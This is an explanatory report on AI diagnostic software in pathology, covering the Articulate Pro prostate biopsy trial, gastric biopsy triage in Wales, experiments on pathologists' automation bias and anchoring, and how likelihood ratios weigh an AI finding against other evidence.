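A correct flag also helps only if the pathologist accepts it. In a second study for the FDA, 12 pathologists, ten of them generalists, read 772 slides with and without the software. The company had included unusually many tiny and difficult tumours. The pathologists called a positive slide benign in 113 readings without the software, and corrected 41 of these when they used it. They also changed 36 correct benign readings to positive. Sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9% and specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%.

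The pathologists responded to the flags very differently. One corrected eight of nine misses but turned 11 correct benign readings into false positives, while another corrected none of six misses and introduced no new errors. The readers had only routine stains. In practice, immunohistochemistry would probably have revealed many of the false positives before sign-out.

### Articulate Pro

The FDA studies used archived slides, so they did not affect any patient's report. The largest test on live cases in Britain is Articulate Pro, which ran for about two years from June 2022 at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. The Department of Health and Social Care funded it, according to the University of Oxford. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,613 cases, of which pathologists read 1,049 with Paige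 Prostate. The paper labels the hospitals A, B and C without identifying them. The study had four phases.

| Phase | When pathologists saw the AI output | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Never | 564 |
| 2. Pilot | After recording a diagnosis, for practice | 48 |
| 3. Second read | After recording a diagnosis | 397 |
| 4. Concurrent read | Whenever they wished | 604 |

In the second-read phase, pathologists worked up each case as usual, including any extra stains or opinions, and locked their report in the study's software before opening the AI output. The protocol required adjudication if the AI's findings would change the whole case from benign to ASAP or cancer, or the reverse, or if its highest Grade Group differed from the pathologist's. Differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5 did not count, because they rarely affect immediate treatment. The pathologist settled the disagreement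 by ordering immunohistochemistry or asking a colleague, who could see both the first diagnosis and the AI output.

The analysis covers 386 second-read cases from sites A and B. Pathologists changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 of them (5.4%). They raised the Grade Group in 12 cases, lowered it in seven, and changed a benign diagnosis to Grade Group 1 cancer in one case and to ASAP in another. Panels of pathologists, urologists and oncologists at the two hospitals judged that five of the 21 changes (1.3% of all cases) could have affected the patient's management.

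| Before AI | AI grade | Final report | Possible effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 3 | Group 2 | Group 2 | Active surveillance became an option | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Group 2 | Group 4 | Group 3 | Active surveillance was no longer an option | Surgery |
| Benign | Group 1 | Group 1 | Active surveillance became an option | Active surveillance |
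| Benign | None | ASAP | A rising PSA would lead to a repeat biopsy sooner | PSA monitoring |

The final grade matched the software's in nine of the 19 grade changes. In the other ten, it matched neither the software's grade nor the pathologist's first one. In two of these ten, the pathologist had assigned Grade Group 3, the software's grade was 4, and the final report gave 2. Some of the benefit therefore came from the second opinion that the disagreement prompted. Sending biopsies to a second specialist at random would also change some grades, but the study did not include this comparison.

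### The cost of settling disagreements

Those 21 changes required 158 adjudications. The protocol called for adjudication in 142 of the 386 cases (37%), and pathologists chose to adjudicate another 16. That is between seven and eight adjudications for each changed report, and about 32 for each change that might have affected management. Differences in grading led to many of them. The pathologist and the software assigned the same Grade Group to 117 of 183 cancers at site A (kappa 0.51) and 50 of 98 at site B (kappa 0.38). The kappa among the study's pathologists was 0.63 when they graded a set of cases at the outset.

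Site C completed only 11 cases in the second-read phase before the team moved it to the concurrent phase, because the detailed data entry and compulsory adjudication took too long. A laboratory that used second reads routinely would not have to fill in the study's forms, but it would still have to resolve the disagreements.

Breast screening has the same problem. Two people normally read each mammogram, and a third arbitrates if they disagree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculates that replacing one of the first two readers with AI would cut reads before arbitration by 46% but increase arbitration reads by 60%.

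### A pathologist who waited for the AI

Second-read studies rely on the pathologist's first recorded diagnosis being the one they would have made without AI. One of the five important cases in Articulate Pro casts doubt on this. The pathologist had seen a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering immunohistochemistry. They expected the AI to flag the area, so they recorded the case as benign and waited. The software did flag it, and immunohistochemistry helped to establish a Grade Group 1 cancer.

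The study counts this as a change due to AI, but the pathologist would probably have ordered the stain even without AI. The case also shows how a second read could cause a miss. If the software had not flagged the area, the pathologist might have been reassured and signed the case out as benign.

Knowing that the software will check the case could also make pathologists more cautious. At site A, pathologists diagnosed ASAP in 9.2% of cases in the second-read phase, compared with about 6% at baseline and 3.9% in the concurrent phase. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have looked harder, or overthought cases, so that the AI would not find something they had missed. They accept that the difference may be due to chance.

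### How accurate the software was

Browning and colleagues also scored the software alone, for each whole case. They counted both cancer and ASAP as positive.

| Phase and site | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second read, site A | 96.7% (204 of 211) | 59.0% (23 of 39) | 76.7% |
| Second read, site B | 96.4% (106 of 110) | 76.9% (20 of 26) | 83.3% |
| Concurrent read, site A | 99.3% (267 of 269) | 89.6% (60 of 67) | 96.8% |
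| Concurrent read, site B | 100% (123 of 123) | 82.4% (28 of 34) | 100% |
| Concurrent read, site C | 95.3% (81 of 85) | 100% (26 of 26) | 86.7% |

The software rarely missed a definite cancer. Of its 17 misses, two were cancers and 15 were ASAP, which Paige did not train it to recognise as a separate category. The negative predictive values are low partly because about three-quarters of these patients had cancer. Eight of the 11 pathologists answered a survey at the end of the study. All eight were confident that a case without flags would usually be benign, and they ranked this reassurance as the software's most useful function. In the second-read phase, however, about one unflagged case in five turned out to be ASAP or cancer.

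The reference standard was the final signed-out diagnosis, which the pathologist reached after seeing the AI output, so the software may look more accurate than it is. A cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed counted as a correct negative, and a false flag that the pathologist accepted counted as a correct positive. The problem is worse in the concurrent phase, where the pathologist might never have formed a separate opinion and the protocol did not require adjudication.

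The increase in specificity at site A, from 59% to 90%, is also hard to explain, because the hospital used the same software throughout. Browning and colleagues attribute it mainly to the small number of benign cases. But the 95% confidence intervals (42% to 74%, and 80% to 96%) do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The mix of cases or the way pathologists reached a benign diagnosis may have changed.

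### Faster reports and fewer extra stains

Browning and colleagues compared the concurrent phase with the baseline to measure the effect on the laboratory's work. Turnaround time runs from the specimen's arrival in the laboratory to sign-out, so it includes time when nobody is working on the case.

| Site | Mean turnaround, baseline to concurrent | Adjusted change (95% confidence interval) | Cases with immunohistochemistry, baseline to concurrent |
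|---|---|---|---|
| A | 163.4 to 130.6 hours | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) | 38.9% to 24.1% |
| B | 134.4 to 140.1 hours | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) | 25.7% to 14.0% |
| C | 302.7 to 274.3 hours | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) | 40.0% to 20.7% |

Only site A had a statistically significant reduction in turnaround time. Most of that reduction came after the laboratory had handed the case to the pathologist, and all four pathologists became faster. Site A had built the AI into its laboratory computer system, so pathologists could open it directly from the case. At site B, a second pathologist routinely reports every case before the multidisciplinary meeting, and the meeting date largely determines when the report is ready. Site C's reduction was almost as large as site A's, but it had fewer cases and more variable times, and only two of the four pathologists in its concurrent phase had also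 taken part in the baseline.

The drop in immunohistochemistry is more convincing, because it occurred at all three hospitals and remained after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. The odds that a case needed these stains fell by half at site A, by 57% at site B and by two-thirds at site C. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review from October 2026, reports a similar reduction in CONFIDENT P, another prospective trial of AI for prostate biopsies. Yet only one of the eight Articulate Pro pathologists who answered the survey agreed that AI might reduce their requests for these stains.

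Fewer stains are an improvement only if pathologists left out the ones they did not need. The proportions of benign, ASAP and cancer diagnoses and the spread of Grade Groups did not differ significantly between the two phases at any hospital, which is somewhat reassuring. But these comparisons would not detect a few missed cancers. No independent panel checked the cases that pathologists signed out without immunohistochemistry.

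### Limits of the Articulate Pro results

The study compared turnaround times and stains before and after the AI was introduced. The pathologists gained experience between the two phases, and other changes at the hospitals could have affected the results, although Browning and colleagues know of no major changes to procedures there. A randomised trial could have separated these effects from the AI's.

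All 11 pathologists specialised in urology, and Browning and colleagues describe them as a self-selected group with an interest in AI. General pathologists report most British prostate biopsies. They might gain more from the software because they make more mistakes that it could correct, but they might also be less able to recognise when it is wrong.

Staff from Paige, which developed the tool, co-wrote the study. The company helped design the study and prepare the paper but, according to Browning and colleagues, had no part in analysing or interpreting the data. The hospitals excluded only 14 of 1,660 cases because of AI problems, but they did not record failures systematically, so technical failures might have been more frequent than the study suggests.

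Browning and colleagues estimate that the software could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 British patients a year. They applied the rate of changed reports in the second-read phase to every laboratory in the country, but that rate depended on adjudicating about two cases in five. The reductions in turnaround time and stains came from the concurrent phase, which had no compulsory adjudication, so a hospital cannot assume it would get both benefits from the same workflow.

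### Gastric biopsies in Wales

Articulate Pro did not test triage. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It covers 848 consecutive stomach biopsy cases from March to June 2025 at three Welsh health boards, which run the hospitals in their areas. Pathologists first reported every case without AI. The team then ran Ibex's gastric software on the cases and compared its findings with the reports.

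The software flagged all 40 cases that the team counted as malignant, including high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal growth that has not yet invaded) and high-grade lymphoma. It also raised 23 false cancer alerts. With only 40 cases, the software could still have a true miss rate of about 7%, by the same calculation as for the 104 cancers in Texas.

The software also found eight lesions that the original reports had missed. One was a cancer that a pathologist had signed out as a benign ulcer. After the software marked it as probably malignant, the hospital's clinical lead re-examined the slide and confirmed adenocarcinoma with immunohistochemistry. The other seven were small areas of intestinal metaplasia, a change that makes the stomach lining resemble that of the intestine and raises the risk of cancer. Those patients went on to have surveillance. The software missed five of the 98 cases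 of intestinal metaplasia.

Reviewers re-examined only cases where the software and the original report disagreed, and they knew what each had concluded. A cancer both had missed would therefore have counted as benign. The 100% sensitivity means the software flagged every cancer that either it or the pathologist had found. Ibex employees co-wrote this study too.

The team simulated the triage, so no pathologist read a case earlier because of it. The hospitals had put 34 of the 40 malignant cases on the urgent pathway and the other six on the routine one. Across health boards, the median time from biopsy to report ranged from 9 to 15 working days on the urgent pathway and from 14 to 26 on the routine one. The software flagged all six malignant cases on the routine pathway, so a laboratory that reordered its queue by these flags could have read them as soon as it had scanned the slides.

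It is uncertain how much time those six patients would have gained, because the 14 to 26 days include the time to transport, process and stain the tissue, which triage cannot shorten. The software would also have moved forward 45 routine cases with precancerous changes or other significant findings, and up to 15 false alarms. With the six cancers, that makes up to 66 of the 361 routine cases, or nearly one in five. With the same number of pathologists, the remaining patients would have waited longer, including one whose significant but non-cancerous finding the software had missed.

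## How AI advice changes a pathologist's judgment

When a pathologist signs out a case with the help of AI, the patient depends on the pathologist to notice if the software is wrong. Tests of the software alone cannot show how often pathologists notice. Saraf and colleagues, for example, tested their prostate tool without any pathologists using it. They describe automation bias in pathology as an important risk that researchers do not yet fully understand. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong.

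### Commission, omission and anchoring

Automation bias can lead a pathologist to follow wrong advice (an error of commission), for example by reporting cancer because the software marked a benign gland. It can also lead the pathologist to overlook something the software did not flag (an error of omission).

Features that an AI tool misses are harder to guard against than features it marks wrongly, because a wrong mark at least shows the pathologist where to look. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) describes a small study in which pathologists graded tumours with a research tool that shows them the evidence for each grade. They graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with the tool and 7 of 12 without it. In all three cases they got wrong with the tool, they focused mainly on the evidence it presented, overlooked features it had missed and assigned too low a grade.

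Breast screening provides stronger evidence. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

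Some software assigns a diagnosis to every slide, which makes errors of commission hard to distinguish from errors of omission. If the software labels a carcinoma "low-grade dysplasia" and the pathologist agrees, the pathologist has both followed wrong advice and missed a cancer.

Anchoring occurs when a number or suggestion that someone has already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. It can affect even people who check for themselves. If the software estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, a pathologist who reports 40% without examining the cells shows automation bias. A pathologist who examines them carefully and reports 30%, but would have reported 20% without seeing the software's figure, shows anchoring. Researchers can rarely observe how carefully someone checked, so they usually infer both effects from how far people move towards the advice.

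### The tumour cell experiment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

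The participants first assessed 20 images of breast and bowel cancer without AI. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI estimate, outlines of the cells that the software had detected, and example images meant to explain the estimate. In both rounds, they assessed half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI model rather than invented advice. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

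The participants' estimates were closer to the true percentage with the AI, and the overall improvement was statistically significant. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Everyone worked alone in the first round and with AI in the second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

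To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates. An earlier, shorter report, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), contains the same counts.

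Participants became more accurate on average even though they lost more correct judgments than they gained. This is possible because moving an estimate from 70% to 60% can remove ten points of error without affecting whether the sample is judged suitable for sequencing, while moving one from 23% to 27% hardly changes the average error but can reverse that decision.

The 7% rate is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was already wrong. The share of correct judgments that participants gave up when the AI was wrong must be higher, but the published counts are not detailed enough to calculate it. On the other hand, no participants repeated the task without AI. Someone who first estimated 23% might have said 27% two weeks later without any advice, so the 38 cases probably include some ordinary variation.

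Time pressure did not change how often participants abandoned correct judgments. They abandoned 19 correct judgments out of 280 both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. This evidence is weak because the errors varied so much that a difference of eight points between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance. As the researchers acknowledge, a countdown is also unlike the pressure of a long worklist.

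### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the software estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the true figure is 18%, moving halfway towards the software's estimate has taken this pathologist from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side.

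The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and their remaining distance from the advice. In the example above, it also gives 0.5. But if the pathologist had moved away from the advice and settled on 15%, the original ratio would be −0.25, while the adjusted one would be 5 / (5 + 25), or 0.17. A small move towards the advice and a move away from it can therefore give the same adjusted value.

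The average in the experiment was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also modeled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's. The participant's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the participant's own.

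A weight of about 0.5, which means splitting the difference, is sensible if an adviser is as accurate as you are and makes different errors. People usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, though general practitioners gave AI estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. It is more worrying that participants also moved towards the AI's figure when it was further from the truth than their own, though by less.

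These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. A second estimate made without AI would also tend to resemble the AI's figure, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. The difference between the timed and untimed estimates is more convincing, because participants had AI advice for both.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, or about 0.18 between participants with less than five years of experience and those with more than 15. Participants were more confident with AI than without it, and relied on it most when they were most confident in their assisted estimate. A pathologist's confidence after seeing the AI output is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it.

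### Wrong advice about diagnoses

An older study from Stanford University tested AI advice about the diagnosis itself, a broader task than estimating a percentage. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists, three of them trainees, to distinguish the two most common cancers that arise in the liver. Each pathologist diagnosed 80 slides with AI and without it, at least two weeks apart. Average accuracy was 89.8% without AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice greatly improved accuracy in some cases and greatly reduced it in others, so the average changed little.

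| Slides | Accuracy without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (grade 3 tumours) | 0.76 | 0.947 | 0.310 |
| Easier (grades 1 and 2) | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.654 |

The table exaggerates the harm, because the figures without AI cover all the slides, and the model probably made its mistakes on the more difficult ones. Comparing only the slides that the model got wrong avoids this problem, and on those slides a pathologist's odds of a correct diagnosis with AI were still only about a quarter of the odds without it. Both trainees and specialists in digestive diseases were affected. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was weak. The team trained it on tissue from only 20 slides, and it was wrong about 16% of the time.

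In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists with varying experience read 115 slides of larynx biopsies with and without AI. They classified each as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Immunohistochemistry cannot settle these distinctions. With AI, the pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%.

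The software missed six of the 39 carcinomas. Eight pathologists each read these six slides with the wrong advice, and they missed the carcinoma in 19 of the 48 readings. In five of the 19, the pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI. Two less experienced or non-specialist readers accepted labels of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia, while two head and neck specialists chose high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. The researchers conclude that young pathologists are the most vulnerable to over-reliance, but five readings are very little evidence for a difference between groups.

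In 15 readings, the pathologist made the opposite mistake, calling a carcinoma high-grade dysplasia although the software had identified it correctly. The software also labelled three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, but the pathologists corrected all three.

The largest of these studies, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is a trial of software for lung pathology. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, in random order. The tasks included diagnosing frozen sections, which pathologists examine during surgery, and identifying the origin of tumours that had spread to the lung. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. All eight pathologists improved, and the four junior ones improved most.

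The software gave wrong advice in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched that advice in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. By comparison, pathologists corrected 477 of their earlier mistakes when they had the AI.

| Study | Assisted readings | Readings with wrong advice | Correct judgments lost to wrong advice |
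|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | Not reported | 38 (6.8%) |
| Larynx, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues (carcinomas only) | 312 | 48 | 5 (1.6%) |
| Lung, Guo and colleagues | 5,264 | 120 | 12 (0.2%) |

The rate of harm in the lung trial was low mostly because the software was seldom wrong. In both the larynx and the lung studies, about one in ten readings with wrong advice ended in a new error. If the lung software had been wrong in 10% of readings instead of 2.3%, and the same share of those had ended in a new error, harm would have occurred in about 1% of all readings, or about 50 instead of 12.

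When the lung pathologists had been right without AI, wrong advice led them to switch to the wrong answer at least 31% of the time. They received wrong advice in 120 readings, and in at least 81 of these they had also been wrong without AI. In the other readings, at most 39, they switched to the wrong answer 12 times. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, found a similar rate when they asked pathologists, residents and a few medical students to look for dividing cells in images of brain tumours. Participants who had been right on their own abandoned the right answer about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong.

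Yet the lung pathologists made more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. About 440 of their assisted diagnoses were wrong, and the software had been right in roughly 340 of these cases. Making pathologists more suspicious of AI could therefore cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents, at least with software this accurate.

All these rates depend on the reference standard. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of radiology images, reports that the measured rate of over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when researchers replaced the original labels with an independent standard, partly because they also analysed fewer images. All the remaining cases were errors of omission, in which participants agreed with the AI that an abnormal image was normal. Participants could not have accepted a false alarm, because the AI raised none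 under the new standard.

### Radiologists and invented advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on automation bias in medical imaging, found a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

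| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez warns against applying these figures to routine screening, because the system was wrong far more often than real products are and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment also compared different mammograms, some with right suggestions and some with wrong ones, rather than the same mammograms with and without AI. This matters because readers may get the same cases wrong without AI. In the lung trial, pathologists were right in only 22% of readings with wrong advice, which looks as bad as the radiologists' results, but they had got most of those cases wrong without AI too.

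Wrong advice from a colleague may mislead a pathologist as easily as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Recording a diagnosis first

A second read gives pathologists their own diagnosis to compare with the AI output, but the comparison cannot reveal an error that the pathologist and the software share. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using the tumour cell experiment. Participants were more likely to stay close to the AI's figure in the second round when it was close to their mistaken first estimate. This may partly reflect consistency, since anyone who repeats an earlier estimate also stays close to advice that agreed with it. The countdown weakened the effect,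 although the researchers had expected the opposite.

In one study, doctors used AI to help judge the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong judgment that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

Pathologists have used this workflow on live cases, notably in Articulate Pro, but that study did not measure how often they followed wrong advice. The liver, larynx and lung studies did not test this workflow, because their pathologists made their unaided and assisted diagnoses in separate sessions weeks apart. None of these studies randomly assigned pathologists to see the AI output before or after recording a diagnosis and then compared how often wrong advice misled them.

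In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, reassessed them with AI, and explained their changes. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that these changes in confidence may reflect passive reassurance rather than a fresh assessment of the image.

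Recording a diagnosis first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Rosbach and colleagues propose testing such steps on pathologists who are short of time. Gu and colleagues warn that these steps could also make doctors reject correct advice. In their experiment, eight of the 29 participants who used the AI kept it off most of the time and turned it on briefly for each image, without being told to. Gu and colleagues do not report whether these eight made fewer errors.

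### Explanations, heat maps and confidence scores

Developers often add explanations so that users can judge whether to trust a result. In several experiments, pathologists were given explanations and still followed wrong advice. The liver and larynx software displayed heat maps of the areas that most influenced the result, and the tumour cell software showed the cells it counted. But none of these studies compared the same software with and without explanations, so they cannot show whether explanations reduced or increased errors. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their example images may have made participants trust the AI more.

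Many pathologists do not look at explanations that they have to open. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the software offered a heat map, a confidence level and similar examples for each suspected dividing cell. Participants opened this information for 15% of the AI's suggestions on average, and for about four seconds at a time. Fourteen of the 29 never opened it. Sánchez writes that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction and may not reflect how the model reached it. A convincing explanation could therefore increase trust in a wrong result.

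Confidence scores are more promising. The larynx software displayed a percentage and a label of high or low confidence. When confidence was high, the AI raised pathologists' agreement with the reference standard from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.81. When it was low, the AI made almost no difference. All six carcinomas that the software missed had low scores, so a pathologist who distrusted every low-confidence result would have doubted the software in all six cases. The less experienced readers followed the advice anyway. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence results, but they have not tested one.

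The software can also give a high score to a wrong finding, as it did for two of the three high-grade dysplasias that it mistook for carcinoma. The liver software displayed the probability of each diagnosis, but its mistakes still misled pathologists. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has since recommended displaying probabilities, teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test any of these measures.

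### Training and extra readers

Pathologists in the larynx study had a video tutorial and a written guide to the software, including its confidence scores. The researchers concluded that this was not enough for less experienced readers, but they did not compare trained with untrained pathologists. They say that testing the effect of training would require following people from the start of their specialist training into their first years of practice. French medical education has included a compulsory AI course since 2023, but the course does not yet specifically cover over-reliance.

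A randomised trial of other physicians suggests that general education about AI may not be enough to keep them from being misled by its errors. In the trial, described by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

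Gu and colleagues also displayed a prominent warning to rely on one's own judgment, and let users switch the AI off or change its sensitivity. Every participant had all these features, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them worked. The researchers did test combining several readers, by taking the AI-assisted answers of three randomly chosen participants and counting a cell as dividing if at least two had marked it.

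| Measure | One reader with AI | Majority of three readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 73.5% | 96.4% |
| Accepted correct advice after an initial mistake | 77.9% | 85.2% |
| Marked cells that were truly dividing (precision) | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Dividing cells found (sensitivity) | 81.7% | 84.3% |

Combining three pathologists' answers was the only remedy in these experiments that reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. But the researchers combined the answers by computer afterwards, so nobody knows how the pathologists would behave if they could discuss a case or knew that others would read it. Few laboratories could afford to have three pathologists read every case instead of one.

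### Planted test cases

Researchers have planted AI errors to measure how well pathologists catch them. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts checking labels on dividing cells failed to reject a significant number of planted false labels. Laboratories could also plant errors as part of their quality checks, but none of these studies tested whether regular practice with planted errors makes pathologists more alert.

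Planting errors in the software's advice is worth trying because it would give pathologists more practice at catching wrong advice, with immediate feedback. With software as accurate as the lung tool, they would otherwise see wrong advice in only about one case in 44, and might not discover that it was wrong. The laboratory would have to use archived cases with established diagnoses, so that no patient's report depended on whether the pathologist caught the error. It would also have to keep planted errors fairly rare, or pathologists might learn to distrust good advice.

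A pathologist who rejects 15 of 20 planted errors has a measured rejection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. As with checks for drift, a laboratory would therefore need to combine results over many months or from several pathologists.

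## Weighing an AI finding against the other evidence

An AI output is one piece of evidence. The pathologist also has the slide, any extra stains or deeper cuts (further slices from the same block of tissue), the patient's history, the MRI scan and perhaps a colleague's opinion. How far the output should change the diagnosis depends on how likely disease already was and how much the output adds to the other evidence.

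### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result should raise or lower the probability of disease. It compares how often a result occurs in people with the disease and in people without it:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The ratio multiplies the odds of disease, which are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111.

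In the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI output. At site A, the software flagged 204 of the 211 cases with a final diagnosis of cancer or ASAP (suspicious glands that are not enough to diagnose cancer), a sensitivity of 96.7%. It left 23 of the 39 benign cases unflagged, a specificity of 59.0%. The positive likelihood ratio is therefore 0.967 / 0.410, or about 2.4, and the negative likelihood ratio is 0.033 / 0.590, or about 0.056.

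If a pathologist puts the probability of disease at 10%, the odds are 0.111. A flag from the AI software multiplies those odds by 2.4, which raises the probability to 21%. If the software flags nothing, the probability falls to 0.6%.

| Probability before the AI output | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% |
| 75% | 88% | 14% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 85% |

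At site A, a flag was weak evidence of disease because the software also flagged four in ten benign cases. The absence of a flag was much stronger evidence against disease, but it could not rule out disease that was already likely. For example, it lowered a 75% probability of disease to 14%.

These ratios are rough. With only 39 benign cases, uncertainty in the specificity alone means the positive likelihood ratio could be between 1.7 and 3.8. In the concurrent phase, the same software at the same hospital had a positive ratio of 9.5, which would raise a 10% probability to 51%. A laboratory should therefore calculate the ratios from its own test cases and use them to judge how much weight to give an output, but it should never calculate the diagnosis from them.

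The likelihood ratios also depend on what the pathologist is looking for. Browning and colleagues report that at site A the software flagged all 188 cancers but only 16 of the 23 ASAP cases. For telling ASAP from benign tissue, the negative likelihood ratio is about 0.52, so the absence of a flag only roughly halves the odds of ASAP and should give little reassurance to a pathologist who is unsure about a few odd-looking glands.

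### Two readings of the same image

If the pathologist's 10% estimate comes from examining the slide, multiplying it by the software's likelihood ratio counts some of the evidence twice. The calculation is valid only if the software's errors are unrelated to the pathologist's. But both assessments are based on the same image, and a blurred scan or a slice that cuts only the edge of a gland can cause errors in both.

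*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If the other also flags the patient and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%.

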